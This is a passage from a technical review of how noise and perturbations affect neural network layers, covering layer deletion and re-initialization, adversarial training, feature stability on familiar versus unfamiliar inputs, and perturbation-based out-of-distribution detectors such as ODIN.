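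Zhang and colleagues re-initialized one block at a time and averaged the effect over all blocks except the first of each stage. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Dataset | Test error, intact (%) | Test error, one block re-initialized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 |
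| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 |

A single block matters less in the deeper network and more on the harder dataset. Resetting all the individually dispensable blocks at once in a ResNet-152 gave poor results, but Zhang and colleagues could reset about half of the layers with much less damage by grouping them differently.

Which layers are critical can depend on the task. *Hyperplane Arrangements of Trained ConvNets Are Biased* (2020) reports that in VGG-19, layers 9 and 10 are critical on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, while every layer is critical on ImageNet. But Arora and colleagues found that training a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 raised the layer cushions mainly from layer 8 upwards. Training can therefore make a layer pass on real activations more strongly than noise even when the network's accuracy hardly depends on that layer's training.

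Tolerance of new weights is also weak evidence of tolerance of noise in the input. Zhang and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen block of a small ResNet with an untrained one at each prediction. The network still classified 89 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 7 percent under a strong adversarial attack.

### Deleting or swapping layers

Deleting a layer from a residual network resembles injecting noise. A transformer layer adds a_l + m_l to the residual stream, so deleting it has the same effect as adding the perturbation −(a_l + m_l). The direction of this perturbation is far from random, and the layer determines its size. A network without residual connections has no stream to carry the rest of the activation past the deleted layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) summarizes a 2016 study, *Residual networks behave like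 ensembles of relatively shallow networks*, which found that ResNets withstand the loss of a layer but convolutional networks without residual connections do not.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia language models, which had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The test text resembled the models' training data. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so neighbouring layers can to some extent work in either order.

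The 72 to 95 percent range evidently does not cover the first layer. Deleting or swapping that layer was catastrophic, and the models then spread their probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, without which all later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also found the first layer crucial.

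The evidence about the last layer is less consistent. Swapping the last two layers broke the Pythia models, while GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions. In the deletion test of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, only deleting the first layer noticeably changed how well the model predicted text. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because it was trained with dropout and has fewer parameters per layer, but their experiments could not separate these causes. They also found that MLP outputs have the largest norms in the final layers. Removing a late layer is therefore a large perturbation, and few layers remain to absorb it.

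### Training layers to resist attack

Deletion and resetting damage a finished network. Another approach is to train for robustness in only some of the layers and see how much robustness results. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, added noise to hidden layers during training. Instead of drawing it at random, they chose the direction that most increases the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each hidden layer, the noise r is updated by

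r ← (1 − η) r + (ε/k) g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activation, k is the number of steps per batch of images, ε is the total step size and η controls how quickly old noise decays. The next forward pass adds r to the layer before its activation function, and training adjusts the weights to keep the loss low all the same. The method is cheap because ordinary training already computes g.

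In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, robustness was highest when Liu and colleagues added noise to only the first four layers. When they added it to a single layer, the benefit shrank the deeper that layer was. The network with noise in its first four layers classified 91.7 percent of clean images correctly, against 92.1 percent for an ordinary VGG-16. Under a strong attack by an adversary with full knowledge of the network, it scored 28.9 percent and the ordinary one scored 0. Its errors on corrupted images were about 76 percent of the ordinary network's. Adding Gaussian noise to the input images during training instead raised those errors to 117 percent of the ordinary network's.

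Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that shallow layers are the best place to add noise, which is narrower than their conclusion that shallow layers matter most for robustness. Noise added in layer 2 passes through nearly the whole network, so nearly every later layer can learn to resist it, while noise added in layer 12 trains only the layers at the end. The update rule also doesn't scale the noise to the length of each layer's activation.

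They also derive an upper bound on the effect of noise, which is a sum with one term per layer. The term for an early layer contains the product of all later weight matrices, so they infer that early noise can do more harm. This follows only if the matrices amplify the noise. If each matrix halves it, the term for the earliest layer is the smallest.

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) comes closer to showing which weights provide the robustness. Siddiqui and Breuel divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules and trained each network on either ordinary images or images altered by an attack (adversarial training). They then froze the modules on one side of a cut-off and retrained the rest from scratch on the other kind of image.

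On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if their early modules had received adversarial training. Adversarially retraining only the late modules did not make an ordinary network robust. Retraining the first two modules of a robust network in the ordinary way removed its robustness but barely changed its accuracy on clean images. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut-off one layer at a time through a ResNet-18, the first layer brought the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

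The late modules can't make up for the early ones, perhaps because by the time an attacked image reaches them, its activations are unlike those of any clean image. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the activations of attacked and clean images already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Adversarial training brought the two sets much closer together at every depth.

The division between shallow and deep layers is less sharp on ImageNet, where the middle modules also mattered. That result comes from one architecture, ResNet-50, and a faster, simpler form of adversarial training. It may also reflect how few of the network's parameters are in the early modules. All of these experiments concern worst-case perturbations, so they do not show which layers absorb random noise.

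### Do robust features become rarer with depth?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured how individual features respond to natural corruption, and their result seems to conflict with the finding that noise fades with depth. They gave a trained ResNet-18 a clean image x and a corrupted version h(x), and compared the output z of each unit for the clean image with its output ẑ for the corrupted one:

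D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

D is a local Lipschitz measure, the change in a feature per unit of change in the input. A feature counts as robust if its D is below a chosen threshold γ. The share of robust features fell from shallow to middle layers and again from middle to deep layers, for both Gaussian noise and fog. The drop was sharpest for strict thresholds.

D and relative error can move in opposite directions, because D divides by the change in the image instead of the length of the feature:

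D = relative error × ‖z‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

Suppose a corruption changes an image by a length of 1. A shallow feature of length 10 changes by 1, and a deep feature of length 40 changes by 2. The relative error halves, from 10 to 5 percent, but D doubles, from 1 to 2. With a threshold of 1.5, the shallow feature is robust and the deep one is not. The share of robust features can therefore fall with depth even as the relative error falls, provided that the deep features are longer. We can't determine from D alone whether they are.

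How much noise a layer removes also depends on where the noise entered. Noise injected at a hidden layer is random in that layer, so much of it lies in directions that the next weights barely stretch. Noise from the image has already passed through earlier layers, which have removed much of the noise that is easy to remove. The matrix M = diag(10, 1, 1, 1) from the earlier example reduces fresh noise from 10 percent of the signal to 5.1 percent. A second copy of M reduces the remaining noise only to 5.0 percent, because nearly all of it now lies along the same axis as the signal. The second copy would still cut fresh noise from 10 to 5.1 percent, so the same layer can look like a strong filter in an injection experiment even if it removes almost none of the noise that comes from the image.

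Fog is even less like random noise. It changes large areas of the image together and lowers contrast, as real mist does, and there is good reason for a classifier to represent such a change.

For these reasons, the ResNet-18 result does not contradict the fading of random noise. But it shows that fading relative error does not guarantee stable features in deep layers when the image itself is damaged.

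Yang and colleagues also tested whether the robust features matter for accuracy. At the first stage, they kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the units, set the rest to zero and fitted a new linear classifier on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when they kept the stable half. They then developed a training method that keeps the filters of stable units and adds shuffled and flipped copies of them. The method helped most at the shallowest position they tried, where it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 32.9 to 34.8 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 points.

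### How shallow layers can filter by frequency

Part of the filtering in shallow layers may depend on spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky is mostly low-frequency, and fine grain is high-frequency. A filter that averages two neighbouring pixels preserves a smooth disturbance that adds 1 to both, because the average also rises by 1. It completely removes a fine-grained disturbance that adds 1 to the first pixel and subtracts 1 from the second, because the average stays the same.

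*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such filtering in "unlearnable" images, which are photographs with faint noise added to stop others from training on them. The noise gives the network a shortcut to the right label, so it learns the noise instead of the picture and then fails on clean images. If some layers remove the noise, the network has to learn from the picture, and its accuracy on clean images should rise.

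The researchers trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with different kinds of unlearnable noise. Some networks started from random weights, while others started from weights pretrained on another dataset and kept two of their four groups of residual blocks frozen.

| Noise in the training images | Accuracy on clean images, from scratch (%) | Two shallow groups frozen (%) | Two deep groups frozen (%) |
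|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.40 | 90.54 | 93.42 |
| Error-minimizing | 18.47 | 64.93 | 43.15 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.25 | 45.76 | 24.83 |
| Autoregressive | 13.91 | 79.27 | 12.41 |

Freezing the shallow groups protected the network far better than freezing the deep ones. In pretrained networks with frozen shallow layers, the cosine similarity between clean and noisy activations stayed above 0.98 in the first two stages. The relative error fell in the first shallow layers and remained low afterwards. In networks trained from scratch on the noisy images, the relative error grew steadily with depth.

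Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing frequency spectra. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, while the unlearnable noise has relatively more at middle and high frequencies. Weights trained on natural images respond mainly to patterns common in those images, so noise with a different spectrum changes a layer's output very little. The layer cushion is based on the same idea.

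Two further experiments support this explanation. When Wang and colleagues attached extra classifiers to the shallow layers during pretraining, which pushed those layers to respond to image content, the noise became even less effective. When they designed noise that kept the shallow layers' statistics close to those of clean images, it remained effective despite the frozen layers.

The networks trained from scratch had learned to use the noise as a shortcut, which would explain why they amplified it. The comparison doesn't show that networks trained from scratch on clean images would amplify the same noise.

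The filter depends on the particular weights as well as on frequency. Noise designed using a network's pretrained weights kept accuracy down to 28 percent on networks with those weights, but accuracy was 45 percent or more on networks with other pretrained weights. This helps reconcile the result with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that adversarial vulnerability begins in ordinary shallow layers, because an attacker who knows the weights can avoid the directions that those layers suppress.

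### What depends on depth, architecture and training

The most consistent finding is that the first layer is important. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2024) replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random values in 50 ResNet-50 classifiers. The classifiers were trained on essentially the same ImageNet images but with different methods. The first convolutional layer and the final classification layer were critical in all 50. Layers that reduce the image's resolution were often critical too, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

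The role of the other layers varied with training. One convolutional layer in the third stage had an average criticality of 36 percent, where 100 percent means that new weights completely change the output. In a network trained with PixMix, which alters the training images, the same layer reached 95 percent. Adversarial training made layers in the first two stages more critical, and stronger attacks during training increased the average effect. Three of four self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, left many layers in the last three stages dispensable.

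Networks with residual connections often still work after a middle layer is deleted or its weights are replaced. This tolerance comes largely from the architecture, since networks without residual connections break when they lose a layer. It isn't evidence that middle layers actively remove noise, because the residual connections also carry noise past them.

Noise injection gives different results for deep layers in different networks. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes Walking Noise, a method that adds noise to one layer at a time to find how much each layer can tolerate before accuracy collapses. According to the paper, early layers in convolutional networks may amplify noise, middle layers can compensate for it, and late layers are often fragile. Maksimov and colleagues, however, found that noise in the last hidden layer did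 the least harm in their small sigmoid networks. They also found that multiplicative noise, which scales with each unit's output, did less damage than additive noise.

Architecture also matters within a single transformer layer. *Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (2026) describes adding Gaussian noise, scaled to each coordinate, to small language models just before the last weight matrix of either the attention part or the MLP part. The two places differed in sensitivity, and three versions of the model with different training gave almost identical curves. This difference comes from how the layer is built, whereas the difference in the 50 image classifiers, which share an architecture, came from training.

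## Are features more stable for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones?

In most measurements on image classifiers, small changes disturb features more when the input is unfamiliar. The best-supported explanation is that trained weights amplify familiar activations more than unfamiliar ones but amplify noise about equally in both cases. The difference is often modest and depends on what is unfamiliar about the input, and a few observations suggest the opposite.

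A direct test would add the same noise at several depths, for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and compare the resulting changes in every deeper layer. Such experiments seem rare. The comparisons below instead change the input image and measure the effect in one layer or at the output. Here, "feature" means a layer's whole activation unless single units are mentioned.

### On and off the training data

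Novak and colleagues moved an input along closed paths and measured a network's sensitivity all the way round. The network had 20 ReLU layers of 200 units and classified MNIST digits. They trained it 128 times, averaged the results, and used three kinds of ellipse:

- through three training digits of different classes,
- through three training digits of the same class,
- through random vectors about as long as the training images.

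At each point they computed the norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels. The norm dropped markedly near the training digits and stayed flat along the random ellipses. Length can't explain this difference, since the random vectors were typically as long as the images. Between the digits, the norm was lower when all three belonged to the same class, presumably because a blend of two sevens looks more like a digit than a blend of a seven and a three.

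Part of the drop may come from the softmax function instead of from stable features. With two classes, the slope of a probability p with respect to the gap between the logits is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the probabilities of a confident network barely respond even if its logits move as much as ever. Novak and colleagues derived a similar result for n classes. If the slopes of the logits are roughly the same everywhere, then

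√(nM/(n−1)) σ_y(1 − σ_y) ≲ ‖J_y‖ ≲ √(2M) σ_y(1 − σ_y)

where σ_y is the probability of the true class, J_y is its row of the Jacobian and M is the average squared slope of a logit. Measurements on CIFAR-10 test images agreed with these bounds. A low Jacobian norm is therefore partly a sign of confidence. This also accounts for some awkward exceptions, in which misclassified test images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. A network that is confidently wrong is as insensitive as one that is confidently right.

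Their second measure, which avoids the softmax, counts how often the network's units switch on or off along the same paths. A ReLU network is linear between these switches. There were fewer switches near the training digits, and the count was again flat along the random ellipses. Training produced this pattern, since in another network the training images came to lie in areas with few switching boundaries. The hidden layers therefore become more nearly linear around the training data, but they could still amplify noise there, as a linear function can. Because the familiar points came from the training set, the experiment also can't separate familiarity from memorization.

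In one study, autoencoders, networks that compress an input to a few numbers and then rebuild it, became less predictable on unfamiliar images but not uniformly more sensitive. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, trained nineteen autoencoders on the handwritten digits of MNIST and tested them on ten sets of images with random pixels. They examined the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, which give the factors by which the network stretches small changes along certain directions. On digits, the nonzero eigenvalues had an average size just below 1. On random images, they generally varied more, and their mean depended on the mean brightness of the pixels.

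Agarwala and colleagues use a sphere to show why sensitivity can either increase or decrease. Suppose a network moves every point straight to the surface of a sphere of radius 1. A small sideways change to a point at distance 0.1 from the centre becomes ten times as large, while the same change to a point at distance 10 shrinks to a tenth. Neither point starts near the sphere, yet the first seems fragile and the second robust. The difference is only in the absolute size of the change, because a sideways change of 10 percent of a point's distance from the centre is still 10 percent on the surface for both points.

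### The same small change on different photographs

Random pixels are an extreme case of unfamiliarity. Regmi (2025), in *AdaSCALE*, made the comparison with ordinary photographs. The classifiers were trained on ImageNet, and the unfamiliar images came from seven other datasets. Regmi changed 5 percent of each image's colour values by a fixed amount, choosing the values with the least influence on the predicted class. In the last layer before the output layer, Regmi then added up the absolute changes in the 1 percent of units that had responded most strongly to the original image.

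The total was larger on average for the unfamiliar images, both in a standard ResNet-50 and in adversarially trained ones. The table gives the average total for each unfamiliar dataset divided by the average for ImageNet. "Near" and "far" are the benchmark's labels for how closely a dataset resembles ImageNet.

| Unfamiliar dataset | Distance from ImageNet | Ratio, weaker adversarial training | Ratio, stronger adversarial training |
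|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | Near | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| NINCO | Near | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| ImageNet-O | Near | 1.69 | 1.72 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Textures | Far | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Places | Far | 1.30 | 1.16 |

All the ratios are above 1, but they don't rise with distance. With weaker adversarial training, the average ratio is 1.59 for the near datasets and 1.31 for the far ones. One possible reason is that very unfamiliar images produce weaker activations, so there is less activation to change. Regmi found that the strongest units had lower activations on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If that also holds for the networks in the table, the ratios for relative error are higher than these, because the larger change on unfamiliar images is divided by a smaller activation.

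Regmi's explanation is that familiar images activate learned features reliably, while the strong activations on unfamiliar images are more arbitrary and shift easily. Choosing the strongest units probably exaggerates the effect, because a unit that ranks among them by luck is likely to weaken after any disturbance, and luck matters more on unfamiliar images. The contrast was clearest in the strongest units, so the ratios may not hold for the whole activation. The totals also varied widely from image to image.

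### How an input can miss the filter

The weight matrix M = diag(10, 1, 1, 1) illustrates a likely mechanism. For an input along the first axis, M reduced 10 percent noise to 5.1 percent. For an input of length 1 along the second axis, M leaves the length of the signal at 1 but increases the length of the noise from 0.1 to about 0.51, which is 51 percent of the signal. Nearly all of this noise lies along the first axis, which M multiplies by 10.

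Most real unfamiliar inputs would fall in between. If a share p of the squared length of x lies along the first axis, then ‖Mx‖² = 1 + 99p, and 10 percent noise in the input becomes noise of √(0.2575/(1 + 99p)) times the signal in the output.

| Share of the input along the stretched axis (p) | Relative error after M (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 0.25 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50.7 |

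A random direction in four dimensions has an average share of 0.25, and at that share the relative error stays at 10 percent. An input with no particular relation to the weights therefore gets no benefit from filtering, but its relative error doesn't grow either. The error grows only if the input lies less along the stretched direction than a random input does on average.

The 51 percent figure also depends heavily on the small number of dimensions. With 99 unstretched directions instead of three, it falls to 14 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for an input along the stretched axis. The unaligned input's percentage is still ten times higher, but its noise has grown by less than half.

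Applying M a second time widens the gap. For the aligned input, the relative error stays near 5 percent. For the input along the second axis, the signal still has length 1, but the noise along the first axis grows from 0.5 to 5. The output now points almost entirely along the first axis, as it would for a familiar input.

In all these cases, the absolute change after one copy of M is 0.51. The same noise changes a linear layer's output by the same amount whatever the input, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs can differ only in relative error. The differences in absolute change that Regmi found must therefore have another source. One may be the ReLU, because different images switch on different units, which changes the network's Jacobian.

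Extending this example to real networks is an inference, because Arora and colleagues define the layer cushion only for training inputs. For other inputs, the alignment has to be measured.

### Do unfamiliar activations line up with the weights?

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, made such measurements. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made the test images gradually less familiar by rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs. Let φ_i(x) be the activation that enters the weight matrix W_i. The first measurement compares what the weights pass on for unfamiliar and for training inputs:

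E_OOD ‖W_i φ_i(x)‖² / E_train ‖W_i φ_i(x)‖²

In the later layers, this ratio consistently fell as the images became less familiar, and the decline grew stronger as the activations passed through more layers.

The second measurement is the share of the activation's squared length that lies in the directions the weights stretch most:

‖V_topᵀ φ‖² / ‖φ‖²

where the columns of V_top are those directions, the top right singular vectors of the weight matrix. For M, with its single stretched axis, this is the share p. It too fell on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues found the same trends in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. In smaller networks, the trends appeared with batch normalization, with layer normalization and with neither.

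The noise-sensitivity formula shows that a weight matrix filters fresh noise less well when it stretches the activation less, so the falling share implies weaker filtering on unfamiliar images. But Kang and colleagues used noise only to make images unfamiliar and did not inject it into hidden layers, so their measurements show the likely direction of the effect but not its size.

They also have a theoretical reason to expect poor alignment. In deep ReLU networks without biases, training with very small steps tends to produce weight matrices of almost rank one, which preserve one direction and erase the others. An extreme version of M would be diag(10, 0, 0, 0). It would erase an input along the second axis, but the noise would still contribute 0.5 along the first axis, so the output would be only noise.

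Most real networks have biases, and as the signal fades, these constants come to dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift towards a fixed answer, usually close to the best answer a network could give without the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. They found this pattern across eight datasets, including one of product reviews, and with three training objectives.

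Some unfamiliar inputs were exceptions and produced longer activations. Adversarial images did so throughout an MNIST classifier, possibly because the attack pushes activations towards the directions that the weights stretch. In a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs, blur shortened the activations, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, lengthened them and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can therefore align well with the weights if it happens to resemble something the network learned to detect.

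Two other papers support the general picture of misalignment. Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t forget the nullspace!*, identified a failure in which data from a new domain lie in the nullspace of the learned features, the set of directions that contribute nothing. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split activations into the components that matter most and least to the final classifier, and found that the least important components distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images better than the most important ones. Much of what sets unfamiliar images apart evidently lies in directions that the final weights hardly stretch.

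One result looks like a direct test of stability but is better read as further evidence about alignment. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly perturbs the part of an activation z outside a main subspace and adds up the distances moved. Activations of unfamiliar inputs tend to drift further. Each step moves the activation by

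z_{t+1} − z_t = U_⊥ (A_t − I) U_⊥ᵀ z_t

where the columns of U_⊥ span the directions outside the subspace, A_t is a random matrix and I is the identity matrix. The size of the step is proportional to the part of z that already lies outside, so activations with a larger outside part drift further by construction. No layer processes the activation between steps, and the drift can't show whether a layer would filter noise.

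In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) measured how often each connection in a fully connected layer was significant for each class. A connection counts as significant if the product of its incoming activation and its weight is large compared with the sum of all such products entering the same unit. They then compared these frequencies between classes using KL divergence. A high average divergence means that different connections are significant for different classes.

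| Network | Separation between classes, ImageNet | Separation between classes, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.3650 | 0.0635 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2271 | 0.0776 |
| ViT-B/32, an image transformer | 0.1211 | 0.0335 |

ImageNet-R depicts familiar classes in a new style, as artistic renditions. Separation fell to between a sixth and a third of its ImageNet value, but the two averages cover different sets of classes because ImageNet-R includes only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000. Entropy, which measures how inconsistently the members of a class use their connections, rose in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but fell in InceptionV3.

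In InceptionV3, more connections were significant on the renditions than on ordinary photographs. Misalignment could produce this result. If an activation doesn't match a unit's weights, the positive and negative products largely cancel, leaving a small sum, so more of the individual products are large by comparison. Another possible cause, which Khaitan and Banerjee suggest, is that normalization layers use training-data statistics that don't suit the new images. They injected no noise, so their results bear on alignment and only indirectly on stability.

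### Observations that point the other way

*how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the opposite of Regmi's finding. Its author changed images slightly and used cosine similarity to compare one convolutional layer's activation before and after the change. The activation changed direction more for ordinary photographs than for photographs the author had scribbled on in an image editor.

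The proposed explanation is that a network discards information irrelevant to its task. It uses more of its activation space for the kinds of input it was trained to tell apart and compresses the rest, so a small change in a compressed region has little effect.

The evidence is thin. One reader noted that the post gave the measure for only four images and that two of them differed little. The reader also objected that a network may well change quickly in some parts of the familiar region and slowly in others. In reply to other comments, the post's author argued that the method should work on any part of a network and pointed to another user's replication in language models.

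The evidence for the compression itself is better. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) report that unfamiliar inputs gather near a single point in a trained network's feature space. They usually locate this point by averaging the activations of images with random pixels. Pictures of clothing gathered there in a small network trained on MNIST digits, as did general ImageNet photographs in a network trained on faces.

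Their explanation starts before training, when a network with random weights sends nearly all inputs to about the same place. During training, the feature F(x) of any input x moves according to

dF(x)/dt = −Σ_m Θ(x, x_m) ∂L/∂F(x_m), with Θ(x, x_m) = (∂F(x)/∂θ)(∂F(x_m)/∂θ)ᵀ

where the x_m are the training examples, L is the loss and θ stands for the weights. Θ is large if a change of weights that moves the feature of x_m also moves the feature of x. Training examples pull strongly on inputs similar to themselves and weakly on others, so unfamiliar inputs stay near the starting point. Kang and colleagues attribute a similar convergence to fading signals and constant biases. The two accounts are compatible, and both predict that unfamiliar inputs end up with similar activations.

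Activations that gather near one point aren't necessarily stable under noise. If a network maps two very different images to nearly the same activation, the activation can still change a lot along the line between them, as long as those changes nearly cancel. Compression also shrinks the signal along with the noise. Suppose the part of the activation that is specific to one image has length 10 for familiar images and length 1 for unfamiliar ones, and the same noise moves the activation by 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The unfamiliar activation moves less, but the change is 20 percent of its image-specific part, compared with 5 percent for the familiar one.

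Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which familiar images were more sensitive than unfamiliar ones. That work perturbed each image along the gradient of a score that measures familiarity, rather than in a random direction. The matrix M shows why this reverses the result. Let the score be the length of Mx. A step of 0.1 along the gradient raises the score by 1 for an input along the first axis, but by only 0.1 for an input along the second. Random noise of length 0.1 moves both activations by about 0.51, so an input that is more sensitive to a step along the gradient isn't necessarily more sensitive to noise.

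### Can the forum result and Regmi's both be right?

Measuring relative instead of absolute change does not reconcile the results. The cosine already does not depend on absolute size, and expressing Regmi's changes as a share of the activation would probably make familiar images look even more stable than unfamiliar ones.

The choice of cosine over distance explains more. Like relative error, cosine can mislead when all inputs share a large component. The table extends the compression example with a shared component of length 10, at right angles to the part specific to each input.

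| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | 10 | 10 |
| Component specific to the image | 10 | 1 |
| Change caused by the noise | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Turn of the whole activation | 2.0° | 1.1° |
| Change as a share of the specific component | 5% | 20% |

The cosine makes the familiar image look less stable, although noise has damaged the information about the unfamiliar image far more. The forum result could therefore be correct even if filtering is weaker on unfamiliar inputs. But this requires noise to move unfamiliar activations less in absolute terms, and Regmi found that it moved the strongest units more on unfamiliar inputs.

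Depth might account for the rest. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares each unit's outputs on familiar and shifted data by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In a ResNet-18 tested on corrupted CIFAR images, the distance was generally smaller in intermediate layers than in the last layer before the classifier. This measures the effect of the corruption itself, not of further noise added to the corrupted images. Together with Kang and colleagues' finding that signals fade mainly in later layers, the result suggests that familiar and unfamiliar inputs may differ little in stability until late in the network. A middle layer could then show no gap, or a reversed one. However, the forum author used the third-last convolutional stage, which is not early in the network, and this weakens the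 explanation.

The two experiments also used different kinds of unfamiliar image. Regmi used complete photographs from other datasets, while the forum experiment used familiar photographs partly covered by a scribble. If the scribble replaces fine texture with flat colour, it may make the activation less responsive for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Flat colour is also common in training photographs, for example in clear skies and blank walls. The forum experiment used only four pictures and did not compare them with familiar images of this kind, so its result is much weaker evidence than Regmi's, which covers seven datasets.

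## Can a small perturbation reveal that an input is unfamiliar?

A small perturbation can help reveal that an input is unfamiliar, but whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs react more strongly depends on the perturbation and on the quantity measured. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and rejects those with low scores. Some detectors perturb the image or a hidden activation and use the response in the score, so their success is indirect evidence about sensitivity. Most of these measure the response at the output. In methods that involve a hidden layer, "feature" means the layer's whole activation, except in one method that uses directions found by a sparse autoencoder.

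### How to grade a detector

One of the two standard measures researchers use is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent, and a perfect detector gives 100 percent.

The false positive rate at 95 percent true positives, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. With 1,000 images of each kind, the threshold is the score that 950 familiar images exceed. If 347 unfamiliar images also exceed it, FPR95 is 34.7 percent.

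A detector can do well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95, because FPR95 depends heavily on the few familiar images with the lowest scores. For example, the baseline in the next experiment has an AUROC of 95.3 percent but still accepts more than a third of the unfamiliar images.

### ODIN, step by step

The simplest detector uses the largest softmax probability as its score, since networks tend to be more confident on familiar images. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to this detector.

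1. Divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Call the largest resulting probability S(x; T).
2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to the pixels and keep only its signs.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score: x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).
4. Run x̃ through the network and accept the image if S(x̃; T) is above the threshold.

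Step 3 is an adversarial attack in reverse, because it makes the network more confident in the answer it already gives. For small ε, a first-order expansion shows how much the score gains:

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

The last term is the sum of the absolute slopes, since each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its own slope. Suppose two images start with a score of 0.50 and ε is 0.001. If the absolute slopes add up to 200 for the first image and 50 for the second, the scores rise to about 0.61 and 0.53, so a threshold can separate them.

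ODIN therefore works if the gradient is larger on familiar images. Liang and colleagues found that it was larger on CIFAR-10 images than on most of the unfamiliar datasets. This also tended to be true when they compared images with equal scores.

This seems to contradict Novak and colleagues, who found that class probabilities were least sensitive near the training digits. The temperature explains much of the difference. Let m_i be the lead of the top logit over logit i, and p_i the softmax probability of class i at temperature T. Then

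∇ₓ log S = (1/T) Σ p_i ∇ₓ m_i

At T = 1, the softmax flattens a confident network's response because the probabilities of all classes but the top one add up to only 1 − S. A high temperature removes this flattening. At T = 1,000, every p_i is close to 1/N for N classes, and the gradient depends on how the top logit's average lead changes with the input.

ODIN's gradient also reflects only changes that affect the score. As the matrix M showed, a familiar input can respond more strongly than an unfamiliar one to a step along such a gradient and still have a smaller relative error under random noise.

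With a DenseNet (an image classifier whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7 to 4.3 percent on crops from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. That result is now mainly of historical interest. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a standard CIFAR-10 network, ODIN's FPR95 averaged 63.8 percent over six unfamiliar datasets, compared with 37.2 percent for the plain softmax score.

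### Why one score rises more and another falls more

Chen and colleagues start from the opposite observation: perturbations reduce confidence more on unfamiliar images. Their method, PRO, takes several small steps that lower the score and keeps the lowest value along the way:

g*(x) = min g(x + δ), over all δ that change no pixel by more than ε

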